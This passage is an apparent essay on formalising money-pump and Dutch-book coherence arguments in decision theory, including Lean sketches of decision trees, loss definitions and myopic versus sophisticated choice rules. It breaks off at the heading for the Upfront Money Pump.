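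Armstrong says that you are vulnerable only insofar as you deviate from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* reports the result as an equivalence between immunity and all the axioms except continuity. But the person with the apple and the orange violates completeness, and nobody can pump her. She neither prefers one fruit to the other nor is indifferent between them, so by Armstrong's definition a swap between them can't be part of a pump. The equivalence can hold only for agents whose preferences we have already assumed to be complete.

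A money pump against someone who violates independence also needs at least one trade after a chance event, such as a die roll. The first section's violator prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but reverses his preference when both chances shrink by a third. He could still rank these four lotteries from best to worst without a cycle. If he does, and all the trades happen before any chance event, he can't be exploited under any of the three acceptance rules.

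### Adding chance to the trades

The man whose preferences violate independence holds a ticket that pays $1 million if the die shows 1 to 4. Before the roll, you offer to swap it, for $1, for a ticket that gives him a coin toss for $3 million if the die shows 1 to 4. He accepts, because he prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. If the die then shows 1 to 4, you offer him $1 million in place of the coin toss, for another $1. He accepts again, because he prefers the certain million. Compared with refusing both trades, he ends up $2 poorer if the die shows 1 to 4 and $1 poorer if it doesn't.

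This works on an agent who judges each offer alone. For an agent who looks ahead, *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a different decision tree. The agent already holds the ticket for the coin toss, and the exploiter charges a small fee to go away. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer the certain million after a roll of 1 to 4. The agent knows he would accept, so refusing would give him a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which he likes less than the ticket. He therefore pays to keep a ticket he could have kept for free.

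Both trees include an offer made after a chance event. The game in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* allows no such offers, because the bookie makes every offer before testing any proposition. This restriction would matter for our man, though the paper's author doubts that it makes a difference. If you offered him the million before the roll, on condition that the die shows 1 to 4, you would only be offering his original ticket back, and he would refuse.

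To cover these cases, the offer class has to contain decision trees with chance nodes. Petersen takes his trees from a construction that Peter Hammond published in 1988. A tree has eight components: a finite set of nodes, the three subsets into which it divides (choice nodes, chance nodes and terminal nodes), a function giving each node's immediate successors, an initial node, a function giving the states of the world that are still possible at each node, and a function giving the consequence of each terminal node. In Lean it's tempting to use something shorter:

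```
inductive Tree (Event Outcome : Type)
  | done   : Outcome → Tree Event Outcome
  | choice : Tree Event Outcome → Tree Event Outcome → Tree Event Outcome
  | chance : Event → Tree Event Outcome → Tree Event Outcome → Tree Event Outcome
```

Every tree of this type is finite and has a starting point, so we don't have to prove either. But the tree doesn't record which states are still possible. After the die has shown 1 to 4, the type allows another chance node on the same event, with a branch for 5 or 6. Hammond's version rules out that branch. Labelling chance nodes with bare probabilities would be worse, because we couldn't say that two chance nodes depend on the same roll, and therefore couldn't say that the man is poorer whatever the die shows.

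Gambles can also make an agent exploitable under a stricter acceptance rule. The coffee drinker was safe under the strict rule, but suppose her options include drinks whose sugar content depends on the colour of a card.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| G₂ | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| G₃ | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

If the card is red, she prefers the outcome of G₁ to that of G₂, and for the other colours she can't taste the difference. Gustafsson assumes that rational agents prefer a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in one that has some chance of happening. So she prefers G₁ to G₂. For the same reason she prefers G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁, so her strict preferences form a cycle. Gustafsson uses gambles like these to argue for Suzumura consistency (which he calls Strong Acyclicity) without assuming completeness.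 The same axiom therefore follows either from the weak rule or from the strict rule together with a premise about gambles.

A larger offer class generally makes exploitation easier to prove, because one tree that exploits the agent is enough and there are more trees to choose from. It makes safety harder to prove, because the agent must avoid exploitation in every tree. An exploitation theorem is therefore stronger if it uses a smaller offer class, and a safety theorem is stronger if it covers a larger one. For example, one of Petersen's safety theorems covers only trees in which the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Another drops that restriction for agents who predict their own later choices.

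*On Money Pumps* (2001) gives its own formal definition of invulnerability and shows that behaviour can be invulnerable even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive choices that follow a ranking, the paper adds a requirement to take opportunities and two further conditions.

### Whether the fee and the tree exist

A pump that charges a fee works only if the agent will pay it. Gustafsson secures this with a premise he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference: if you strictly prefer X to Y, there is some souring of X that you still prefer to Y. Without this premise, agents could escape every pump by preferring never to pay for anything. In a formal file, the premise requires the set of options to contain such a souring. For example, if money comes in whole cents and somebody prefers tea to coffee by less than a cent, no monetary souring of the tea satisfies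 the premise.

*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* proves its version of this premise instead of assuming it. It lets money be any number system with the usual arithmetic and ordering, including systems with infinitely large and infinitely small amounts. It shows that we can extend any preferences over propositions to include an artificial money of this kind. In the construction, infinitely large sums outweigh everything the agent already cares about, and ordinary sums only break ties. A small enough fee therefore always exists, whatever the agent's original preferences. The post points out that this would not be true if amounts of money had to be real numbers.

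The drawback of this generality is that the victim may lose only a kind of money that matters to it when everything else is equal. The post describes its money and contracts as imaginary objects in hypothetical questions to the agent. I think that's acceptable for testing whether preferences are consistent, but "loses money" then sounds worse than it is.

A pump also needs its tree to be possible. In Gustafsson's example, someone can stay at home, go to Rome or go mountaineering. If the only alternative is Rome, she would rather stay at home. She prefers Rome to mountaineering. If the only alternative is mountaineering, she would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying would be cowardly. Her preferences don't form a cycle, because staying at home when she could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when she could have gone mountaineering.

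Now suppose she also prefers mountaineering to staying-at-home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome. Her strict preferences then form a cycle, but nobody can build the pump, because they would have to offer her a choice between mountaineering and staying-at-home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome. That choice is impossible, since Rome isn't the only alternative if mountaineering is on offer.

Gustafsson replies that the agent is entitled to care about cowardice but not about the list of alternatives as such. On this view, staying at home when the only alternative is Rome is the same outcome as staying at home without being a coward. He thinks she could face a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, so the pump is possible again. The reply depends on a view about what it is rational to care about, and people who reject that view can still hold her preferences.

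The `Tree` type above implicitly treats every tree as possible. Its `done` constructor accepts any outcome, so Lean accepts a tree that offers "at home, when the only alternative is Rome" beside "mountaineering". To avoid this assumption, the file needs to define which trees are possible, and the theorem has to produce one of those.

### Pricing bets together

Bets bring in a premise about how prices add up. Suppose the agent from the first section, who bought two $1 tickets at 60 cents each, one on rain and one on no rain, has credence 0.6 in both outcomes. The choice between the strict and weak rules hardly matters here. Each ticket is exactly fair by her odds at 60 cents, so she would refuse both under the strict rule, but she would accept both at 59 cents and still lose 18 cents.

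If we offer her both tickets as a bundle for $1.20, she refuses, because she can see that exactly one will pay out and so the bundle is worth $1. To derive the loss, we need the Package Principle, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states as an explicit premise: if you ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, you ought to pay X + Y for both.

Selling the tickets one at a time doesn't avoid the premise. After buying the rain ticket, she chooses between keeping only that ticket and paying another 60 cents to hold both. If she values her holdings as a whole, the second ticket raises their value from 60 cents to $1, so she will pay at most 40 cents for it. She pays 60 cents only if she ignores the ticket she already has.

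*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* tries to money-pump an agent who prices a bundle differently from its parts. Suppose she starts with both tickets and values the pair at $1. The bookie buys the pair for $1.01 and then sells the tickets back for 60 cents each, leaving her with the same tickets and 19 cents less. But she buys back the second ticket at 60 cents only if holding the first doesn't affect how much she will pay for it. The post assumes this when it requires the agent to value contracts independently of one another, so the pump relies on the principle it is meant to support.

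In a formal file the premise can do nearly all the work. Suppose the price of a set of tickets depends only on what the set pays in each state, and a sure dollar costs a dollar. If prices also add up, then

price(rain) + price(no rain) = price(both) = $1.

This is already the law of probability that we wanted, and we reached it without introducing a bookie. The woman with two credences of 0.6 violates the hypotheses, so a theorem that assumes all of them would not apply to her.

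Prices can also fail to add up for ordinary reasons. Alan Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a separate work from the encyclopedia entry of that name, gives two examples. If you need the winnings from two bets together to afford a bus ticket, the pair is worth much more to you than the sum of what each bet is worth alone. And a man who is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood should be less confident of her mood once he has bet on Labour, because she hates him betting on politics. Hájek argues that we can't simply exclude such cases, because somebody might violate the probability laws only in those cases, and the Dutch book theorem would then be false of that person.

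The agent could also quote one price for buying and another for selling. Suppose she will buy a ticket on rain for up to 40 cents and sell one for no less than 60, and has the same prices for no rain. If she buys both tickets, she pays at most 80 cents and gets back $1. If she sells both, she receives at least $1.20 and pays out $1. You can't make a book against her with these tickets, even though her buying prices add up to 80 cents rather than $1. According to a commenter on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, if agents may quote such spreads, Dutch-book-like arguments lead to Dempster–Shafer belief functions, which are looser than probabilities, or to something looser still.

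An agent can also refuse to bet at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the reply that agents always take bets whose expected value isn't negative, and objects that this premise is false. A theorem can still assume it, but then the theorem applies only to agents who bet that way.

### Infinite series of offers

Even an expected-utility maximiser can lose if the offers never stop. In Gustafsson's Infinite Money Pump, you hold A, and the exploiter offers you A with a little money, then A with more, and so on for ever. You can keep your winnings at any time by refusing the next offer. But if you accept every offer, you have to return all your winnings and pay a penalty, which leaves you with A-minus.

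Each swap is a strict improvement, so a myopic agent accepts them all under any of the three rules and finishes with less than it started with. The proofs about chains don't apply because they work backwards from the last swap, and this sequence has none. Hájek describes a similar case by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants to eat as many as she can, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking, whatever she does about the others, even though taking all of them gets her expelled. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that a perfectly rational agent can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book.

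Gustafsson uses foresight to argue that rationality can't require you to accept every offer. If it did, you would predict at the first offer that you would accept the rest, and see that accepting leads to A-minus while refusing leaves you with A. You should then refuse, which contradicts the requirement. To show that accepting every offer isn't even permissible, he adds the principle that you shouldn't choose an option that could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to. If accepting every offer were permissible, accepting the first could rationally lead to A-minus, so by this principle you would have to refuse it.

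That leaves open what you should do. Always stopping at the first opportunity doesn't work, because the exploiter can begin by offering to go away for a fee slightly smaller than the final penalty. If you stop there, you pay to keep something you could have kept for free. Gustafsson only sketches an answer. He argues that any reason for stopping at, say, the thousandth offer would be arbitrary, because nothing is special about that offer and you would no longer find the reason compelling when you got there. So he would refuse to pay the fee and then walk away with A.

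The reply does not help myopic agents, so a safety theorem about them has to exclude infinite series. The `Tree` type already does this, since every path through it is finite. The restriction does no harm to exploitation theorems, because they need only a finite pump. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kemeny and Lehman used the same restriction when they proved the converse Dutch book theorem, allowing only finitely many bets.

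Foresight doesn't entirely remove the problem either. Gustafsson's agent walks away with A and gives up money it could certainly have had. Wherever it stops, it would have done better to stop one offer later. Gustafsson accepts this because his argument rules out only paying for what you could have kept. Petersen's opportunism is stricter about missed gains, but he uses finite trees. If a file combined that standard with infinite trees, no agent who prefers more money to less could be safe, even one who satisfies all four axioms.

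## Defining outcomes and sure loss

The last blank in the formula is Loss. In the previous section, an agent lost if it strictly preferred what it held at the start to what it held at the end. Here are five other candidates:

- Less cash: the agent ends with less money than it started with.
- Exploitation: the agent ends with a souring of what it would have had by refusing every offer.
- Better alternative: the agent strictly prefers some other result it could have had to the one it got.
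- Sure loss: the agent's payoff is negative in every state of the world.
- Weak loss: the agent's payoff is never positive, and it is negative in at least one state.

The easiest definition of loss to write down is ending up with less cash, because it needs only a subtraction. But this definition counts buying a sandwich as a loss, and it misses losses of anything other than money. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses money to fit the story of an exploiter, but what matters to Gustafsson is that the victim ends up certainly worse off in some respect the victim cares about. Someone who swaps a fresh apple for a bruised one has lost in this sense.

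### Paying for what you could have kept

Exploitation is Gustafsson's own definition. He states it as a requirement of rationality, the Principle of Unexploitability. Under this principle, an agent at a node n does not follow the plan P-minus if four conditions hold:

1. X-minus is a souring of X.
2. The agent prefers X to X-minus.
3. P and P-minus are both available at n. P leads to X and P-minus leads to X-minus, and P is the only available plan that amounts to walking away from all the exploiter's offers.
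4. The agent knows at n what decision problem it faces.

We can turn this into a definition of Loss by keeping the first three conditions and moving the fourth into the description of the agent.

The third condition needs more than a decision tree, because the `Tree` type from the previous section has two branches at every choice and doesn't mark either as a refusal. We could treat the second branch as "no" every time, so that walking away means always taking it, but this only suits trees made of offers, like the dean's. If a tree describes a choice between two roads home, neither road is a refusal, and nobody can be exploited there, however badly they choose.

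Gustafsson calls a plan available at a node if the agent can intentionally follow it from there, and he stipulates that every plan in his pumps is available. One objection is that a professor with cyclic preferences can't now secure the plan of keeping contract A, because he knows he would depart from it later. The cycle in the professor's preferences is what prevents him from securing A. Gustafsson replies that he is criticizing those preferences, not the professor's first choice, which may be quite reasonable given them.

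Someone writing a proof file can take either side of this dispute without saying so, through the definition of "available". If it means that the tree contains the path, Gustafsson's argument establishes a loss. If it means that the choice rule permits the path, an agent with only one permitted path can never lose, because there is no other available path to compare it with.

### Worse than what?

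The definition of exploitation uses a baseline (what the agent would have had by refusing everything) and a comparison (souring). The baseline could instead be any result the agent could have reached, and the comparison could be strict preference. The table shows what happens to a professor who starts with contract A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

| What happens | Less cash | Souring of the start | Worse than the start | Souring of an alternative | Worse than an alternative |
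|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He buys a $5 sandwich that he wants | yes | no | no | no | no |
| He makes all three swaps and has A less $60 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The dean leaves after two swaps, and he has B less $40 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| He ends the Three-Way Money Pump with C less $1 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| He refuses a free dollar | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| He picks C from a free choice of A, B and C | no | no | no | no | yes |

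The last row is a problem for the "better alternative" definition. Whichever of the three contracts the professor picks, he strictly prefers another one. The proof that cyclic agents lose then only restates the theorem's hypotheses, which are that he prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. This is the 1955 objection to Mr. S. again, and calling it a loss adds nothing to it. Somebody who thinks cyclic preferences are rational already knows that the professor will always prefer another contract.

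In the Three-Way Money Pump, described in the section on the formula, the agent always ends with a souring of something it could have had. A souring is worse in some respect and better in none, so this result does more than restate the cycle. But a professor who starts with A and ends with C less $1 prefers his new contract to his old one, and the dean has to give up C to get the dollar. Gustafsson thinks that giving an exploiter something for nothing is a separate worry from missing a better result.

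His second reason for rejecting missed alternatives as a test is that everyone who likes money misses a better result if the improving offers never stop, as the previous section showed. This reason doesn't apply to a file that allows only finite trees. In a finite tree, an agent that ranks all the possible results without cycles or gaps can find and choose the best one it can reach. Whether the Three-Way Money Pump counts should therefore depend on his first reason.

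Gustafsson also shows how to turn the three-way case into actual exploitation. Suppose the professor holds a ticket that gives him a one-in-three chance of each of contracts A, B and C. The dean asks for $1 to leave him alone. If the professor refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer him, for $2, the contract he prefers to the one he drew. The professor knows he would accept. Refusing would therefore leave him with an equal chance of each contract and $2 less, while paying now would leave him with the same chances and only $1 less. So he pays, and ends up with a souring of a ticket he could have kept for free. This argument needs the further premise that he cares only about the chances of each result and not about which draw produces it.

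### Certain losses with no minimum

Sure loss and weak loss apply to bets, whose payoffs depend on the state of the world. In Lean, with `S` as the type of states, they are short, and a third definition is worth putting beside them:

```
def SureLoss {S : Type} (pay : S → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ s, pay s < 0

def UniformLoss {S : Type} (pay : S → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ ε : ℝ, 0 < ε ∧ ∀ s, pay s ≤ -ε

def WeakLoss {S : Type} (pay : S → ℝ) : Prop :=
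  (∀ s, pay s ≤ 0) ∧ ∃ s, pay s < 0
```

If `S` is empty, every bet is both a sure loss and a uniform loss, so a file has to include the assumption that there is at least one state. If `S` is finite, sure loss and uniform loss are equivalent, because ε can be the smallest loss.

With infinitely many states, an agent can lose money in every state without there being a fixed positive amount that it always loses at least. Suppose someone will draw a positive whole number n, and a ticket pays 1/n dollars. Whoever gives this ticket away for nothing loses 1/n dollars, which is positive for every n but gets as close to zero as we like.

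A person might really consider that a fair price. Suppose she thinks every number is equally likely. Then each number must have probability zero, because any positive probability, added up often enough, would exceed one. For any N, the ticket pays more than 1/N only if the number is below N, which has probability zero. So the ticket is worth at most 1/N to her for every N, and its fair price is zero. (If she insists on a price of even a tenth of a cent, she comes out ahead whenever n is above 1,000, so the acceptance rule matters here as well.)

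Her probabilities break countable additivity. Under this rule, if infinitely many exclusive possibilities can be listed one after another, their probabilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of coherent betting odds, rejected the rule because it forbids this kind of lottery, according to *Beyond finite additivity* (2024). That paper defends a weaker rule, which also forbids the lottery, and leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity.

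The usual Dutch book for countable additivity uses infinitely many bets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody could make and settle them all, so the loss is purely theoretical. This objection doesn't apply to the 1/n ticket, which is a single bet. The ticket shows that she can be made to lose if Loss means `SureLoss`, but not if it means `UniformLoss`.

De Finetti's followers chose the uniform version. *Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2017) defines prices as coherent when no finite combination of bets has a gain whose supremum (least upper bound) is below zero. The woman's gain on her ticket is −1/n, which has a supremum of zero, so her price is coherent under this definition. The two versions can differ only when a single bet can have infinitely many payoffs. For finitely many bets on events, the gain takes only finitely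 many values, so the two versions agree.

Gustafsson's argument for continuity has the opposite combination, a loss of fixed size that isn't certain. The candy lover from the first section won't accept any risk of death to get a second bar. If she also prefers two bars less a cent to one bar, she will pay a cent to remove a risk of death from a gamble that otherwise gives her two bars, however small the risk is. An exploiter can therefore be almost certain of getting her cent and giving her nothing of value.

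By the definitions above, she has less cash but hasn't lost in any other way, since there is always some chance that the cent saves her life. Gustafsson therefore needs a separate principle, which forbids paying a fixed amount for something that is arbitrarily likely to make no difference. He grants that it may be less plausible than the Principle of Unexploitability, though he still finds it compelling. This principle defines loss differently, so a formal proof for all four axioms would need two definitions of loss.

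### Possible loss without possible gain

Weak loss is easier to prove than sure loss, so it supports a stronger axiom. Consider a coin that could land on its edge, and someone who is 50% confident of heads and also 50% confident of "heads or edge". *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) gives a pair of bets for credences like these. She sells a bet for £5 that pays £10 on "heads or edge", and she buys a bet for £5 that pays £10 on heads. If the coin lands heads or tails, she breaks even. If it lands on its edge, she loses £10, so she can lose money but cannot gain any.

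Her credences obey the probability axioms, provided that she gives the edge a probability of zero, so the ordinary Dutch book theorem doesn't apply to her. To avoid weak losses, she must also satisfy regularity, the rule that everything possible has a positive probability. With finitely many states, regularity and the probability axioms are enough to avoid weak losses. Any combination of fair bets has an expected gain of zero, but if every state has a positive probability, a combination that never wins and sometimes loses has a negative expected gain.

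Abner Shimony and John Kemeny studied this standard in the 1950s. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes Shimony's definition, which describes weak loss in almost the same words as the list above. Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna proved in *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* (2018) that the standard is equivalent to regularity even in logics where an event can be partly true.

The standard cannot be met if there are uncountably many states. Fewer than n mutually exclusive states can each have a probability above 1/n, so the states with probability above 1/2, above 1/3 and so on form a countable list. Every state outside that list has probability zero. For example, a dart can land at uncountably many points on a board, so anyone who assigns a probability to each point must assign zero to some of them and can suffer a weak loss. According to Corsato and colleagues, researchers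 essentially dropped the standard because of restrictions like this.

Corsato and colleagues report that if an agent's prices are coherent and a combination of bets has a maximum gain of zero, the agent gives probability zero to losing money on it. The person with the coin, for example, gives probability zero to the coin landing on its edge. The result doesn't apply to the woman with the 1/n ticket, because her gain has no maximum. She is certain that she will lose, but for any positive amount, she gives probability zero to losing that much.

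### Which states count

Whether someone loses "in every state" also depends on which states we include in `S`. Suppose someone is 90% confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, because she hasn't heard that anyone proved it, and for 90 cents she sells a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true. If the states are all the ways the world could be, the theorem is true in every one of them and she is sure to lose 10 cents. If we add states that she can't rule out, the theorem is false in some of them, where she keeps the 90 cents.

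The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the probability axioms must change with the set of states used to define sure loss. One version of the axioms requires probability one only for tautologies, the truths of propositional logic. An agent can obey this version and still lose for certain by betting against "if b has F, then something has F", which is a logical truth but not a tautology. If we extend the requirement to all logical truths, the agent can still lose for certain by betting against "nothing is both red and green all over". Even if we extend it to all necessary truths, any bet against a known fact is a sure loss if "sure" means "given what is known".

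Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. On this definition, a bet against "nothing is both red and green all over" doesn't show incoherence, because the bet could win if "green" meant "round". Mahtani finds that the Dutch book for the probability axioms meets this definition, but not the one for Reflection, the rule that you should have confidence r in a claim on the supposition that you will later have confidence r in it. The choice of `S` therefore determines which rules a Dutch book can support.

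### When two outcomes are the same

All the comparisons so far assume that we know when two results are the same. Suppose the professor, about to pay the last $20 for contract A, points out that he would be getting "A less $60, when I could have kept A for free" rather than just "A less $60". He likes that outcome less than keeping B, so he refuses. The pump fails even though he still has all the preferences that made up the cycle.

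If outcomes can contain this much detail, the professor always has an answer. Gustafsson points out that any sequence of choices would then be compatible with rules such as acyclicity, because we could remove any violation by describing the outcomes more finely. He blocks this with the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which treats outcomes x and y as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting x for sure and getting y for sure.

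He then has to show that rationality requires indifference between "A less $60" and "A less $60, when I could have kept A for free". He argues that by the time the professor considers the last swap, the chance to keep A for free has gone. He regards that lost chance as a sunk cost and sees no reason to care about it. On his view, paying is irrational while the free option is open, but may be sensible once it has gone.

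Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting what people may care about departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory. The restriction is also open to doubt, because many people would give up a little money to avoid having been cheated, and it isn't obvious that this is a mistake.

In a proof assistant, his principle builds a norm of rationality into the type of outcomes. The natural way to write it is to start with finely described outcomes and form a quotient, a new type in which outcomes that the principle treats as the same are equal. The agent's preference is a relation on this quotient. The preferences of a professor who dislikes having been cheated can't be expressed as such a relation, so they don't violate any hypothesis of the theorem, and `#print axioms` wouldn't list the norm that excludes them.

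The definitions also come in an awkward order, because the file has to define "rationality requires indifference" before it can define any outcomes, although the theorem was meant to establish what rationality requires.

A Lean formalization would also have to address a problem Gustafsson discusses. For the coffee drinker, rationality arguably requires indifference between one lump and two, and between two and three. If that makes one lump the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, then one is the same outcome as three, even though she can taste the difference between one and three. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each with three.

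Lean's `Quotient` accepts only relations that have been proved transitive, so the author would have to build that answer into the relation. `Quot` accepts any relation and merges all items connected by a chain of related items. It would turn all three cups into one outcome, so nobody could prefer three lumps to one.

It is better to keep the detail in the outcomes and state the norm as a hypothesis. If an outcome is a pair of a holding `x` and a history `h`, the hypothesis is

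`∀ x h h', R (x, h) (x, h')`

so the agent finds any holding equally good whatever its history. Anything in the history that the agent may care about, such as having been a coward, has to go into `x`. This has the same effect as the quotient, but a reader can see the assumption and reject it.

### A coherence theorem without trades

Another solution is to let the agent care only about where it ends up. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* studies such agents and gives a toy coherence theorem that involves no trades, fees or exploiters.

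There are finitely many states and a fixed number of steps. From each state, the agent can move to certain others, and each move fully determines the next state. A policy assigns a move to every state at every time. Only the final state has a value. A policy is optimal if, from every state at every time, it leads to a final state at least as valuable as any other the agent could still reach.

Suppose a traveller has three days and can spend each in Rome, Paris or Oslo, with a train between every two cities. Her policy is to stay wherever she is. If this policy is optimal, Rome is at least as valuable as Oslo, because when she starts in Rome she ends there although she could have reached Oslo. Oslo is at least as valuable as Rome for the same reason, since she also stays when she starts in Oslo. The same argument applies to the other pairs of cities, so her policy is optimal only if all three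 cities have the same value, in which case every policy is optimal.

We write x → y if, from some state and time, the policy ends in x although y was reachable. The policy is optimal for a value function u exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every such pair. The general theorem is that every u for which the policy is optimal is constant if and only if a chain of arrows leads from every final state to every other.

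- Suppose there are such chains. Values can't rise along an arrow, so u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(x) for any x and y, and all the values are equal.
- Suppose no chain leads from some x to some y. Give value 0 to x and to everything that a chain from x reaches, and give value 1 to everything else, including y. No arrow goes from a 0 to a 1, because its target would then have value 0. So the policy is optimal for values that aren't all equal.

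Looking only for pairs in which the agent chooses x over y in one place and y over x in another can miss cycles. In the example in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an agent with a cookie takes a carrot instead, an agent with a carrot takes a pizza, and an agent with a pizza takes a cookie. If these are the only choices, no pair is reversed, but the choices form a cycle, so all three foods must have the same value. In the post, the treatment of ties also matters. If an agent must choose at random between equally good options, no values fit this policy, because it never randomises.

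In the terms used earlier, this is a theorem about better alternatives. If the final states differ at all in value, somewhere the traveller ends up with less than she could have had. As in the complete class theorem, the values rank every result against every other, so the theorem doesn't apply to a traveller who can't compare Rome with Oslo.

The result depends on valuing only final states. If the traveller hates trains, staying put is sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover preferences about the journey. If we also allow values for intermediate steps, every policy is optimal for some values, just as every policy maximised some utility function over histories in the section on the formula. The post concludes that coherence is a real constraint only on long-term planning. A commenter replied with the example of Bob, who has the long-term goal of getting out of debt but also wants to act with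 honour all the time, so no value function over final states describes him fully.

Even when only final states have values, the theorem can fail to rule out any policy. Another commenter pointed out that every policy is coherent if the agent can never return to a state and there is only one path between any two states, so that the states form a tree. We can give each final state a value equal to the number of steps we can go back along its path and still have the policy lead to it. Then, from any point in the tree, the policy leads to the reachable final state with the highest value.

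The decision trees in our formula have the same problem if every terminal node counts as its own outcome. A theorem about a single tree can still rule something out if different paths lead to the same outcome. The professor who insists on "when I could have kept A for free" gives every path its own outcome, so the theorem can't rule anything out.

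## Specifying what the agent knows and foresees

The formula still needs its choice rule, C, which takes a preference relation and a decision tree and returns the courses of action that the agent may take. Anything the agent knows about the offers has to enter the theorem through this rule's inputs. If two professors have the same cyclic preferences but their choice rules use different amounts of information, one can lose money to the dean while the other doesn't.

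A file can give the rule any of these inputs:

| What the agent knows | Input to the choice rule |
|---|---|
| the current offer | the option on offer and the option in hand |
| the whole problem | the tree |
| which trees are possible, and how likely each is | a probability distribution over trees |
| part of the problem | a tree with some branches missing |

The acceptance rules in the section on trades used only the current offer.

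A distribution over trees can be rewritten as a single tree with chance nodes, as *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* points out, so it needs no new machinery. Suppose the professor thinks there is an even chance that the dean will leave before making his third offer. We add a coin toss after the second swap. But the professor may then have to compare contract C with an even chance of B and A-minus, and his preferences among the contracts don't determine how he ranks them. K therefore has to contain preferences over lotteries, even if X only forbids cycles.

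An agent can't assign a probability to a branch it has never thought of, so the formula needs two trees, one that the agent uses to choose and one in which we check for a loss. If the agent loses only because of a branch it didn't know about, the loss is weak evidence against its preferences. Petersen's results on agents that are unaware of some branches come later.

### Three ways of choosing

A myopic agent, as before, judges each offer alone. A naive agent considers every plan still available and starts on one whose result it would choose from among all the results, without asking whether it will later depart from the plan. It repeats this at each choice. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account now. It uses backward induction, working out the last choices first and then moving back towards the start. Backward induction assumes separability, which means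 that the agent's choice at any point depends only on what it can still reach from there. The next section covers that assumption and resolute agents, which carry out a plan once they have adopted it.

The `Tree` type from the section on trades contains too little information for a myopic agent. If a branch leads to more offers, it has no outcome of its own for the agent to compare. Gustafsson's diagrams solve this by labelling each choice with what you get if you accept and what you keep if you refuse. In Lean, for trees without chance, we can write:

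```
inductive Offers (α : Type)
  | done  : α → Offers α
  | offer (get keep : α) (yes no : Offers α) : Offers α

def myopic {α : Type} (P : α → α → Prop) [DecidableRel P] :
    Offers α → α
  | .done x => x
  | .offer get keep yes no =>
      if P get keep then myopic P yes else myopic P no

def sophisticated {α : Type} (P : α → α → Prop) [DecidableRel P] :
    Offers α → α
  | .done x => x
  | .offer _ _ yes no =>
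      let x := sophisticated P yes
      let y := sophisticated P no
      if P x y then x else y
```

Here `P x y` means that the agent strictly prefers `x` to `y`. Each function returns the option the agent ends up with. `myopic` compares the two labels, while `sophisticated` compares only where each answer would eventually lead.

In both functions, the agent refuses an offer unless she strictly prefers to accept. This default never matters for the professor in the trees below, but it does for someone with a preferential gap, such as the person from earlier who may swap an apple for an orange, and then the orange for the apple less one cent. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats her case as unclear, since she can't rule out either choice at the second offer and so can't tell what accepting the first one leads to. Under the code above, she can predict that she will refuse the second offer and end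 with the orange. She doesn't prefer the orange to the apple, so she refuses the first offer too and keeps the apple. The code has to specify a choice in the `else` branch, and specifying refusal there removes the permitting pump.

### The Standard Money Pump

The professor holds contract A. He prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A-minus is A less a small fee. He still prefers A-minus to B, and C to A-minus. The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A-minus. If the professor refuses any offer, the dean leaves.

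A myopic professor accepts all three offers because he prefers C to A, B to C, and A-minus to B. He ends with A-minus, although he could have kept A.

A sophisticated professor starts with the last offer.

- Third offer: he would take A-minus, because he prefers it to B.
- Second offer: accepting therefore leads to A-minus, and refusing leaves him with C. He prefers C, so he would refuse.
- First offer: accepting therefore leads to C, and refusing leaves him with A. He prefers C, so he accepts.

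He makes one swap and stops at C, a contract that he prefers to the one he started with.

A naive professor considers all four results. Under the Uncovered-Choice Rule from the section on the formula, A, B and C are acceptable and A-minus is not. If he aims for B, he accepts the first two swaps. By the third offer he can no longer get A, so he takes A-minus. But he could also have settled on A at the start or stopped at C, so he can be exploited in this tree but doesn't have to be.

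The sophisticated professor escapes the pump even if he prefers A-minus to C, a case Rabinowicz considers in *Money Pump with Foresight*. The professor would then accept both later offers. At the first offer, he sees that accepting leads to A-minus, so he refuses and keeps A.

The same reasoning protects a sophisticated agent in any tree without chance nodes where refusing the first offer ends the interaction. The agent correctly predicts the outcome of accepting, and accepts only if it prefers that outcome to what it already holds. To exploit it, the dean has to keep making offers after a refusal.

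### The Upfront Money Pump

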